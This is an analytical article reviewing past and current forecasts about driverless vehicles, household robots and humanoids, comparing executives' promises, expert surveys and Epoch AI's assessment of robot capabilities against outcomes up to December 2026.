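If the forecasts were well calibrated and the two events were unrelated, there was about a 30% chance that neither milestone would be reached by December 2026. A problem that delays cars is likely to delay trucks too, which makes missing both more likely than that. Missing both would therefore be no reason to think the researchers were badly calibrated. They may have been mildly optimistic, but two unresolved forecasts aren't enough to distinguish that from bad luck.

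### Were outside experts as optimistic as executives?

Some people defend the executives by saying that everyone was wrong about driverless cars in those years. Two of the surveys provide a rough check on this claim because they took place within months of well-known promises.

In the 2016 survey, researchers gave automated truck driving a 10% chance of being possible by mid-2021. A few months later, Ford promised its Level 4 car for 2021, and Lyft promised its mostly driverless service for the same year. In April 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. That autumn, among researchers who estimated chances for set years, the median estimate was a 1% chance that an autonomous vehicle would drive better than a typical person within a year.

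These comparisons are imperfect because a Level 4 taxi can stay within one part of a city, which is an easier target than driving well in a wide range of conditions. A researcher could, without contradiction, have expected Ford to succeed while doubting the broader milestone. Musk's promise is the closest match to the 2019 question, since he was describing cars that could drive themselves almost anywhere. It is also the executive promise that differs most from the typical researcher's forecast.

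But individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. Among the 18 researchers who gave years for set chances in 2019, the dates for a 50% chance ranged from immediately to 50 years away. At least a quarter of them gave a 50% chance within five years, so their own median dates have passed. At least one gave a 90% chance within five years. In the other group, one respondent was certain it would happen within five years, and another gave it no chance within ten. Unless Waymo's service counts, the respondents most confident of an early date were as wrong as the executives.

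A minority of the researchers in these surveys therefore shared the executives' optimism, but the typical researcher did not. The respondents weren't complete outsiders. About 80% of those who answered the 2019 survey worked in universities and 35% in industry, with some in both. Zhang and colleagues chose them because they had published at machine learning conferences, so most had no need to know much about brakes, insurance or road freight.

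The consultancy McKinsey also did well with its 2017 forecast of Level 4 vehicles, which gave no probabilities but came true. The forecast described the product much more carefully than most promises from carmakers at the time.

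## What was forecast for household robots before 2020?

Since the 1960s, forecasters have repeatedly expected a general household robot, one machine that can do many different chores in an ordinary home, within about ten to thirty years. Nobody was selling one by 2020. The best-known forecasts came mainly from researchers, whereas the boldest dates for driverless cars came from companies with a product to promote. Most of the researchers named a single year and gave no probability.

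### The RAND experts of 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked 82 experts what the next fifty years would bring. About half worked for RAND or advised it. The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and then answer again. This way, they can learn from each other without a good speaker or a famous name swaying the group. The study had six panels and four rounds, about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per panel in each round.

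The automation panel considered the "widespread use of robot services", with refuse collection, "household slaves" and sewer inspection as examples. For each development, Gordon and Helmer worked out each expert's median date, then reported the median of these dates and the span covering the middle half of them. The span measures how much the experts disagreed, not how unsure each expert was of their own date.

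The panel's median date for robot services was between 1979 and 1990. The list is in order of median date, and robot services come after automatic decision-making in management (1979) and before a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests (1990). Across the whole study, the middle half of the answers typically began two-thirds of the way to the median date and ended at five-thirds of that distance. For a median of 1990, that would be about 1981 to 2007.

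Some panels also gave the years by which they were 90% confident a forecast would come true. These were typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds dates, which would put the 90% date for robot services between 1991 and 2011. If the robot item followed this pattern and required household robots to be in wide use, even its 90% date was too early.

The second condition matters because the item combined three different jobs. Remote-controlled camera vehicles do inspect sewers, so a generous judge could give the panel some credit. Gordon and Helmer seem to have doubted the household part. Their sketch of 2000 includes "many menial robot services", but household robots appear only in their sketch of 2100. They also admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for a single date for developments that would happen gradually.

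A third of the panel expected automation to bring social upheaval. The panel also considered a law to protect household and service jobs from machines, but rated it undesirable and unlikely to help.

The same panel considered "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots". These are listed between the IQ machine and a direct link between brain and computer, so their median forecast date was between 1990 and 2010. By 2020 many new cars had Level 2 systems, which may be what the panel meant by an adaptive autopilot, but no country had automated its highways. Three years after the panel's forecast, Helmer's *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967) gave fully automated highway transport "a good chance" by 2000, the least confident of its three groups of forecasts. The most confident group, which Helmer called "virtually certain", included a permanent colony on the Moon.

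*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) reviews Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study and counts automated language translators among its many predictions that came true. But the study's sketch of the world in 1984 already had translating machines improving communication around the world, so that prediction came true decades late. Population, by contrast, grew faster than the study's experts expected. Bauman notes that they forecast 8 billion people by 2100, and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

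When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the experts' answers moved closer together, and the range covering the middle half typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. But closer agreement doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate, and some of the narrowing may have come from clearer wording. After they reworded the IQ question, that range shrank from 40 years to 16. A later RAND review, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), concluded that the conventional Delphi technique was unreliable and lacked scientific validation. The failed robot forecast was one item among dozens, so it isn't enough to judge the technique, but it shows that a panel can follow a careful procedure and still be far too early.

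### Moravec's universal robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based the dates in his forecasts on the falling price of computing. He estimated how much computing a machine would need to process images as well as the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. He then scaled this up to the whole brain using the number of neurons, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and arrived at 10 trillion calculations a second. He extended the historical fall in prices and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by about 2020 or 2030. Ray Kurzweil later based predictions on similar reasoning.

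Matching a smaller brain takes less computing power, so the method also gives dates for less capable robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates. He expected computing power to grow a thousandfold over the next decade, which should make reptile-like sensing and movement possible. A "universal" robot of this kind would do many physical jobs by running different programs, much as a personal computer does many jobs with data.

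Moravec gave later dates in *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 1999, and in a set of slides called *Robots*. He gave the same computing power, tens of billions of calculations a second, for the slides' first two stages.

| Where | Robot | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991 | Reptile-like sensing and movement become possible | About 2001 |
| Scientific American | Person-sized, lizard-like robots do simple chores | 2010 |
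| Scientific American | Robots match human intelligence | 2040 |
| *Robots* | Frog-like "utility robots" with arms do several tasks | 2015 |
| *Robots* | Lizard-like universal robots do most simple chores | 2020 |
| *Robots* | Robots are comparable to larger mammals | 2030 |

None of these dates has a range or a probability, but Moravec's confidence varied. In Scientific American, he was "convinced" that a useful general-purpose robot would come in the not too distant future, and wrote that "we will see" the lizard-like machines by 2010. In the slides, he wrote that each new kind of robot "may follow" the one before.

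The forecast date for the reptile stage moved from about 2001 to 2010, and then to 2020. The first delay added nine years to the forecast in the eight years between 1991 and 1999, which is faster than a careful forecast ordinarily slips.

### Why computing power was not enough

Moravec is best known today for an observation, now called Moravec's paradox, that should have made him cautious. Many tasks that people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, are easy for machines, while things a small child does without thinking, such as recognising a cup and picking it up, have been very hard for them.

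*Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) recounts that the first electronic computers, in the 1950s, did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, while the first reasoning and game-playing programs matched only individual human beginners at a single narrow task. In the 1960s, computers connected to cameras and mechanical arms took hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black table. They were unreliable and performed "much worse than a toddler".

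The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and those who did it badly tended not to survive, so we inherited the ability to do both very well without noticing the work involved. Arithmetic and formal logic are recent inventions that we do slowly and with effort, so a fairly simple machine can beat us at them. We misjudge which tasks will be hard for a robot because we go by how much effort they take us.

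Moravec was right about the order in which machines would take over work. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) warned that computers might soon automate most tasks involving information while people still did the building, repair, cleaning and transport. But he thought physical work was difficult for robots largely because they lacked computing power, which falling prices would fix. In Scientific American he argued that industrial robots already had arms good enough for manual work, and that the missing part was the artificial brain.

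The computing power arrived earlier than Moravec had predicted, but the robots came later. By 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could do more than 10 trillion calculations a second, at least on work that can easily be split into parallel parts. This was the speed he had expected from a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030. Well before 2020, ordinary computers also had the much lower speed he thought a lizard-like robot would need.

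The price of computing can't have been the only obstacle. A robot doesn't have to carry its computer, so a laboratory could have connected a robot to a far larger machine by cable or radio. The fastest supercomputers passed tens of billions of calculations a second in the early 1990s, but nobody used one to run a robot that could do household chores. In Moravec's defence, a few hours on a supercomputer can't replace years of trial and error, and robotics researchers had only slow machines until about 1990. That defence is weaker for the 2010s, when any robotics laboratory could afford fast computers.

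The most important thing missing was probably the program. A lizard is born with a nervous system that evolution has already adapted to finding food and avoiding obstacles. A computer of the same speed starts with no such skills, and for a long time engineers had to write each one by hand. Machine learning offers another way, but it needs examples. Language programs can learn from vast amounts of existing text, but there was no comparable record of how hands move and what they feel during tasks such as pulling a wet sock out of a washing machine.

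Moravec also seems to have been too optimistic about robots' bodies. An industrial arm usually repeats a planned movement on parts of a known shape, often behind a fence. A home robot needs hands that can hold an egg and a saucepan, and it has to be cheap and safe around children. It also has to handle cloth, which changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Since 2021, companies have developed humanoid robots in further attempts to solve the same problem.

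These explanations were made in hindsight, and it is hard to say how many years each one accounts for. But a forecast based only on computing power left all of these factors out, so even a wide range for the future price of computing would not have covered the time needed to collect examples or develop a better robot hand.

### Gates and the South Korean target

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expected something more modest in his essay *A Robot in Every Home* (2007, first published at the end of 2006). He compared robotics to the early computer business. Gates thought some home robots might look like the humanoids of science fiction, but more would be "mobile peripheral devices" for specific household tasks. The title suggests a prediction that every home will have a robot, but without a date or a probability, nobody can say when that prediction has failed. His claim about what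 kind of robot would be common is easier to judge, and it was right up to 2020.

South Korea's government was bolder. In 2006 its Ministry of Information and Communication was aiming for a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. This was a policy target, closer to a promise than a forecast, and the ministry attached no probabilities to the dates. Most South Korean homes still had no robot in 2020, even counting robot vacuum cleaners. "Every household" was also an extreme standard, since many successful appliances take decades to reach most homes and few ever reach all of them.

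### Does a vacuum cleaner count?

The robot that did reach people's homes was a small, round vacuum cleaner with no arms. The American company iRobot launched its Roomba in 2002, and by 2020 it had sold more than 30 million home robots by its own count, most of them vacuum cleaners. The world has roughly 2 billion households, so even if each robot had gone to a different home and still worked, only about 1.5% of households would have had one. Other manufacturers' sales would raise this figure, but not close to a robot in every home.

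More ambitious products did badly. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers developed Laundroid, a cabinet that folded clothes but took several minutes per item. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot meant as a family companion, reached buyers in 2017, and its maker had sold its assets by the end of 2018. Mayfield Robotics stopped making Kuri, a small wheeled home robot, in 2018. These social robots didn't have to handle objects, so Moravec's paradox can't explain their failure. One likely reason is that cheap smart speakers could already answer questions and play music.

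The robot vacuum cleaner is a clear success for Gates's forecast, since his essay described single-purpose devices like it. Moravec's forecast was less accurate. He expected robots to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010, but only vacuuming had become a common job for home robots by then, and the robots doing it were much smaller than a person. The slides were slightly more accurate than Moravec because they forecast that single-purpose home robots would arrive before the utility robots of 2015. The single-purpose robots did arrive, but the versatile robots with arms that were supposed to follow were not on sale for ordinary homes by 2015, or by 2020.

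The 1964 panel has the weakest claim to have been right. "Household slaves" suggests servants that take over much of the housework, but a Roomba's owner still has to pick up the toys, empty the dustbin and carry the machine upstairs.

Robot vacuum cleaners succeeded by avoiding most of what makes housework hard for machines. They move over a flat floor and never have to grasp anything. They can bump gently into a chair leg without doing harm, and if they miss a patch today they will probably cover it tomorrow. A robot that washes dishes has to handle wine glasses without breaking them. Good sales of robot vacuum cleaners were therefore weak evidence that a robot able to load a dishwasher was close.

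## What can humanoid and home robots do now?

In late 2026 companies are shipping tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs, each year. The best robots, not all of them humanoid, can fold laundry and tidy unfamiliar bedrooms, but they fail often enough that somebody has to be ready to help. No robot yet does the range of housework that forecasters have expected since the 1960s.

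The latest round of forecasts began in August 2021, when Elon Musk announced a humanoid, later named Optimus, at a Tesla event. The table lists some of the best-known claims since then about Optimus and three competitors: Figure's humanoids, 1X's NEO (meant for homes), and Agility Robotics' Digit (which moves goods in warehouses).

| Robot | Date of claim | Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
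|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus | August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| Optimus | April 2022 | First version in production, "hopefully" | 2023 | Missed; first production-standard robots in autumn 2026 |
| Optimus | September 2022 | On sale, probably for less than $20,000 | Three to five years, so September 2027 at the latest | Open; no deliveries outside Tesla yet |
| Optimus | April 2024 | Possible sales outside Tesla | End of 2025 | Missed |
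| Optimus | January 2025 | Several thousand built and doing useful work, with a plan for 10,000 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Figure | January 2025 | Potential to ship 100,000 robots | Early 2029 | Open |
| NEO | March 2025 | Tests in a few hundred to a few thousand homes | End of 2025 | Probably missed; 1X was still expanding tests in staff homes in April 2026 |
| NEO | October 2025 | First customer deliveries, at $20,000, of a robot that folds laundry and tidies | End of 2026 | Open until 31 December |
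| NEO | April 2026 | Production of more than 100,000 a year | End of 2027 | Open |
| Digit | 2026 | An order for 1,000 robots, worth $300 million | Shipping in 2027 | Open |
| Optimus | October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies for industrial work | Around the end of 2027 | Open |

Five of these deadlines have passed, and the companies met only the easiest one, which was for a prototype. Three of the four missed deadlines were Tesla's, so they are better evidence of how well Musk forecasts than of how well the industry does.

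### Robots built and robots at work

Tesla planned for about 10,000 robots in 2025, though Musk thought a total of several thousand was more likely. In January 2026 he admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to a Chinese commentary on the delays, *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026).

Optimus reached a production line later that year. In September, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that output had risen about tenfold in a few months, but that Tesla was having trouble with the hands and with its automated equipment. Tesla announced its first production-standard robots in October. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that the company gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

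Tesla's Optimus production line in Fremont, California, is designed to build a million robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports Musk's estimate that reaching that rate will take at least another year. Before then, Tesla has to improve the robot's AI and make sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use. In early December, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* gave a similar date for large-scale production.

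Musk's date for outside customers has therefore slipped by two years in the two and a half years since April 2024. That is a much worse sign than the slow drift in researchers' dates for truck driving. His 2022 forecast was more careful, because it gave a range of three to five years, but Optimus will miss even that range by a few months if Tesla keeps to its current schedule.

1X has a better chance of meeting its main deadline. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, offered NEO for $20,000 with delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month at a later date. They said it would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from its first day. Customers booked 10,000 robots in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). But each booking required only a $200 deposit, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid*. The deposits would total $2 million,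 compared with $200 million if every customer pays in full.

By the end of April 2026, 1X's new Californian factory had made 17,000 motors. Each hand of 1X's NEO robot can move in 22 independent ways, and if each of these needs its own motor, that was enough for fewer than 400 robots. The first robots went to 1X's own staff. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

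Agility's accounts are rare evidence of how much paid work humanoids do. In the first half of 2026, the company earned $174,362 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It had three robots at its main customer's site. The order for 1,000 robots comes from a related company and works out at $300,000 per robot, fifteen times the price of a NEO.

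The industry shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to a Counterpoint Research count reported by the robotics news site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that at most a few thousand are doing work, according to Nexithon Technologies. Customers bought most of the others for entertainment.

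Some companies are trying to reach homes with simpler machines. Weave Robotics planned to ship Isaac, a $59,000 home robot with two arms, to its first 30 American customers in autumn 2025, according to the blog MishTalk. In its outlook for 2026, The Robot Report (2026) still described robot vacuum cleaners as the exception in an industry that has struggled to get into people's homes.

### Where robots work on their own

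In early 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, assessed how well robots perform 14 tasks without help, which sales figures and promotional videos don't show. It excluded robots that follow a fixed script or are controlled remotely, which rules out most industrial robots in use. For each task it judged the best robot available, whatever its shape.

| Epoch AI's category | Household | Industrial | Navigation |
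|---|---|---|---|
| Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cook simple meals | Assemble IKEA furniture | None |
| Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Water plants, clean a kitchen, take out the trash | Connect cables inside a computer, insert small objects such as keys | None |
| Validated in the lab: robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Fold basic laundry, tidy a bedroom | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | None |
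| Pilot: real use in a limited area or role | None | None | Carry a person through a building, deliver food |
| Production: commercial use with proven value | None | Pick and place varied items | Work underwater |

Robots used in production must meet their field's high standards for safety and quality. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. More mistakes would be acceptable in homes. Epoch AI thinks a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000.

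Robots are better at navigation than at handling objects because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass can't. Warehouses are also easier for robots than homes, since a company can arrange the shelves and keep people away from the robot. A family buys new pans and moves the furniture, and won't want to retrain the robot each time. Epoch AI calls the ability to cope with such changes "transfer", and considers the lack of it the main obstacle to household use.

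Laundry is one of the two household tasks that robots are closest to doing in practice. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence successfully folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items, such as jeans, 75% of the time. They also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to them. Another company, DYNA Robotics, used robots to fold more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and they folded 99% of them well enough. But those towels were similar to one another, while a family's laundry contains many different items.

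Figure's $130,000 humanoid can load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but Figure hasn't shown it handling forks and knives or working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec expected robots to take out the trash by 2010, but when Epoch AI made its assessment, no robot had shown that it could lift a bag out of an indoor bin and close it.

Epoch AI concluded that robots could not do the harder household and industrial tasks reliably enough for widespread commercial use. Robots have improved since then, and some of the 14 tasks may now belong in a higher category. For example, HumanoidMegaHub reported in December that Amazon is running a new 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots. Epoch AI's conclusion still seems right for homes. In July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO had impressive hands but needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.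 In October, NEO still depended on its operators.

### How a robot learns a chore

Until recently, engineers usually built a separate program or trained a separate model for each task. Most leading companies now start with a general model and adapt it, much as developers turn a language model into a customer-service assistant.

Developers often start with a model that has learned from huge numbers of images and texts, so it can already tell a sock from a towel and understand an instruction. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, which pair camera images with how the motors moved next. People make many of these recordings by steering robots remotely. The model can then turn new images and a request such as "put the plates away" into robot movements.

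The last stage is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one particular task. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of these examples for most of the tasks it tried from the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges.

Some companies use other methods. SkildAI trains its models in enormous simulations of many kinds of robot, and 1X uses a model that generates video of what should happen next and works out the movements from that. Fine-tuning a general model seems to be an improvement over training a separate model for each task. Epoch AI reports that when the Toyota Research Institute compared the two in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the fine-tuned general model did at least as well on nearly every task.

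When the model fails, a person can take over. NEO's owners can book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it hasn't learned to do, and the session helps to train it. Particle.news reports that early customers have to accept this arrangement, although they can blur parts of what the operator sees, put rooms off limits and approve each session. When The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, remote operators did most of the chores.

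Using human operators may be a sensible way to collect training data, but it is expensive as a permanent service. If an operator costs $15 an hour and runs a customer's robot for an hour a day, the wages would come to about $450 a month. That is nearly all of the $499 subscription, before 1X has paid for the robot.

### Success rates over a whole chore

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time can still fail often at chores, because chores have many steps. To put away a clean plate, a robot has to find it, grip it, lift it out of the rack, open a cupboard and set the plate down without hitting the others. If a chore has ten steps and any failure ruins it, the robot's chance of finishing is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

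| Success per step | Ten-step chore | Twenty-step chore | Failures per month, doing one ten-step chore a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | About 20 |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 12 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 0.3 |

A robot must therefore succeed at each step about 99% of the time to reach the 90% reliability that Epoch AI thinks home buyers would accept. Going from 95% to 99% means removing four out of every five errors.

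The calculation assumes that the robot can't recover from a mistake, but many mistakes are harmless. If the robot notices each failure and gets one more try with the same odds, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it finishes the ten-step chore about 98% of the time. Correcting errors can therefore help as much as avoiding them. Physical Intelligence's robots often fail at their first attempt to tidy something and then succeed. A second try doesn't fix a broken glass or a burnt dinner, which is one reason cooking is so far behind.

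The effect of a robot's errors also depends on whether a chore is a chain of steps or a batch of separate items. A robot that folds T-shirts with a 95% success rate will usually leave about one in a batch of 20 badly folded, and most people would be satisfied with that.

### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba's maker, iRobot, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that human hands depend on touch far more than people realise. The skin of the palm and fingers has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With numbed fingertips, it took almost four times as long, even though they could still see the match.

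A video of someone lighting a match shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or when the match began to slip. If a robot needs that information to learn the task, more videos won't supply it. Brooks adds that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures in a useful form, but nobody has an equally good way to record touch.

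In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik relays two of Brooks's tests: grasping things without seeing them, and handling several small objects at once in one hand. People can do both, but Brooks says no humanoid company has shown a robot doing either.

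Developers answer that they train robots on more than video. 1X trains NEO on internet video, which can teach it what a task looks like, and on data from 1X's own robots, which teaches it what happens when it pushes or pulls. NEO's hands also have touch sensors. Lambert reports that Tesla has no large fleet of robots in use to learn from, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

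The developers' best evidence is that robots can already do some delicate tasks. A Physical Intelligence robot put a key into a lock and turned it without force sensing, which should be very difficult if Brooks's argument is right. A ByteDance robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time. The Chinese battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs.

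But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across their Olympic tasks. One robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Epoch AI suspects that the company had trained it on that lock. None of these demonstrations covered unfamiliar locks, shoes or battery packs. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few robots that handle varied objects commercially, has force sensors, which fits Brooks's view that touch matters. It also shows that engineers can add a simple sense of touch when they need one.

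Brooks is probably right that video alone is not enough, though few developers seem to be relying on video alone. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* also finds that progress will depend on high-quality training data. Brooks's forecast for 2036 is harder to support, because companies have already begun collecting data on touch and have ten years to collect more. A good test would be to train the same model with and without touch sensors and compare the results on unfamiliar objects.

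Both sides have a commercial interest, since Brooks's current company makes robots for factories and warehouses. Both could also be right, because a robot with hands much clumsier than ours might still be worth $20,000 if it could load a dishwasher and fold clothes every day.

Brooks also warns that humanoids are heavy, tend to fall over, and are unsafe to stand near when they walk. NEO's designers have tried to reduce this risk with a soft body that weighs only 66 pounds (30 kilograms).

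### Forecasts that are still open

The first open deadline is 1X's, on 31 December 2026, and one delivery to a paying customer would arguably meet it. The company's target for the end of 2027 is much harder because it requires ten times the yearly capacity that 1X reported in April 2026.

Outside analysts expected less than the companies did, and their forecasts are holding up better. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast that companies would ship more than 250,000 humanoids in 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, companies shipped them at a rate of about 64,000 a year. Reaching the forecast would take growth of about 41% a year, which looks achievable. Goldman Sachs also expected almost all of the robots to do industrial work, but current sales to theme parks and shops give less support to that part of the forecast.

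Expert forecasts of human-level AI often leave robots out. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and successful forecasters, and treats robotics as a separate subject. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked in spring 2026 when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition covered only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so it could be met even if robots still couldn't do chores such as loading a dishwasher. The typical expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

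Bank of America has made a much bolder forecast of 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060 (Fortune, 2026). Companies have shipped roughly 60,000 since the start of 2025. To get from that number to 3 billion, the world's stock would have to grow by about 37% a year for 34 years.

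## Which physical tasks did AI researchers expect machines to manage by now?

In 2016, machine learning researchers typically expected robots to fold laundry like shop staff by the end of 2021, and to assemble any LEGO set and outrun the fastest people by mid-2026. Within weeks of that last date, a two-legged robot ran a road race faster than any person ever has. Folding robots have become much quicker but probably still fall short of a shop employee, and no robot has come close to building every LEGO set.

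These forecasts include probabilities, and the exact wording of the questions is on record. But few people answered each question, and the conclusion about laundry depends heavily on how the organisers asked about it.

### Who answered the four surveys

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Estimates per task | Test for a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | 24 to 52 | Feasible |
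| Autumn 2019 | 2,652 authors from the same two conferences | 524 (20%), with usable forecasts from 296 | 36.5 on average | Achieved and made public |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of recent authors from the same two conferences | 738 | Probably fewer than 100 | Feasible |
| October 2023 | Authors from six conferences and journals, at 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 (15%) | About 250 | Feasible |

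The evidence on any one task is weaker than the total number of respondents suggests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that each of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey went to a random subset of respondents. Only 30 people answered about laundry, 35 about LEGO and 28 about the race. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, but only five gave usable new forecasts for laundry, too few to show whether individuals had changed their minds.

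The later surveys were closer to repeats. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all of the 2016 questions. The organisers widened the pool for the next survey and offered each participant $50, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The wider pool made little difference to the forecasts for physical tasks. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with the newcomers and found that the two groups' median dates differed by about three weeks for laundry, a month for the race and less than three months for LEGO.

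All six venues publish research on machine learning or AI in general, and none specialises in robotics. Some respondents will have worked with robots, but many probably had no particular knowledge of motors, grippers or cloth. Some also found the questions confusing. In 2023 the organisers discarded 555 answers, about 3% of the total, because the respondent gave an event a lower chance of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

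A task is feasible, in the surveys' sense, if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year.

### Two ways of asking

In each survey, the organisers split respondents at random into two groups. One group answered fixed-probabilities questions, giving the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the survey's test. The other answered fixed-years questions, giving the chance that it would do so within set periods. These were 10, 20 and 50 years, except in 2019, when they were 1, 5 and 10. AI Impacts publishes the median answers for 2016:

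| Task in 2016 | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 95% | 99% |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions | 5 | 10 | 15 | 57.5% | 85% | 99% |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30% | 70% | 95% |

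The sources differ slightly on these figures. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis gives the 20-year chance for laundry as 92%, and the 2017 paper gives the middle period as 25 years instead of 20. Neither difference affects the answers for the ten-year period, which has just ended.

The two kinds of question are logically equivalent, since the answers to both are points on the same curve. Respondents were randomly assigned to one kind or the other, so the two groups should have held roughly the same beliefs. Yet one group gave folding laundry a 90% chance of being feasible by mid-2026, and the other gave it 55%.

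Fixed-years questions usually produce later forecasts than fixed-probabilities questions, and the gap can be very large for distant events. In 2023, respondents who were asked for dates gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while the answers of those who were asked for chances put it at 34 years. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019. They describe the dates from fixed-probabilities questions as 57% earlier, but this seems to be a mistake, because their estimate of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and means about 43% earlier.

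The pattern is less regular for individual tasks. Levermore checked ten of the 2016 tasks and found that the fixed-years answers gave later dates for five, the same for three and earlier for two. For the LEGO task, the fixed-years group was a little more optimistic about the first ten years and more cautious after that.

Nobody has established why the form of the question matters. One plausible reason is that people give ranges that are too narrow when asked for dates. The laundry forecast rises from a 10% chance to a 90% chance in only eight years, which is very confident for a task that robots were then doing badly. Someone asked for the probability "within 10 years" may find it easier to admit uncertainty by answering near 50%.

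Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form gives better forecasts, so in 2017 they averaged the two. This gave a 50% chance after 5.6 years for laundry (roughly the start of 2022), 8.4 years for LEGO (roughly late 2024) and 11.8 years for the race (roughly early 2028).

Some of the disagreement about laundry may be chance. Fourteen people gave dates and sixteen gave probabilities, and their answers varied widely. About a quarter of the first group put their 90% date at least 15 years away, so those dates are still in the future. The second group's estimates of the chance of success within ten years ranged from 10% to 100%. With so few people, replacing two or three respondents could have moved either median a long way.

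### The race

In April 2026 a humanoid built by Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The fastest men take about 57 minutes. At its average pace, the robot would cover 5 km in 11:57, faster than the road record of 12:49 that the Ethiopian runner Berihu Aregawi set in 2021.

Even if its pace varied, the robot must have run at least one 5 km stretch faster than Aregawi's 12:49. A half-marathon contains four such stretches plus about a kilometre, and running all four in 12:49 or slower would have taken at least 51:16, longer than the robot took for the whole course.

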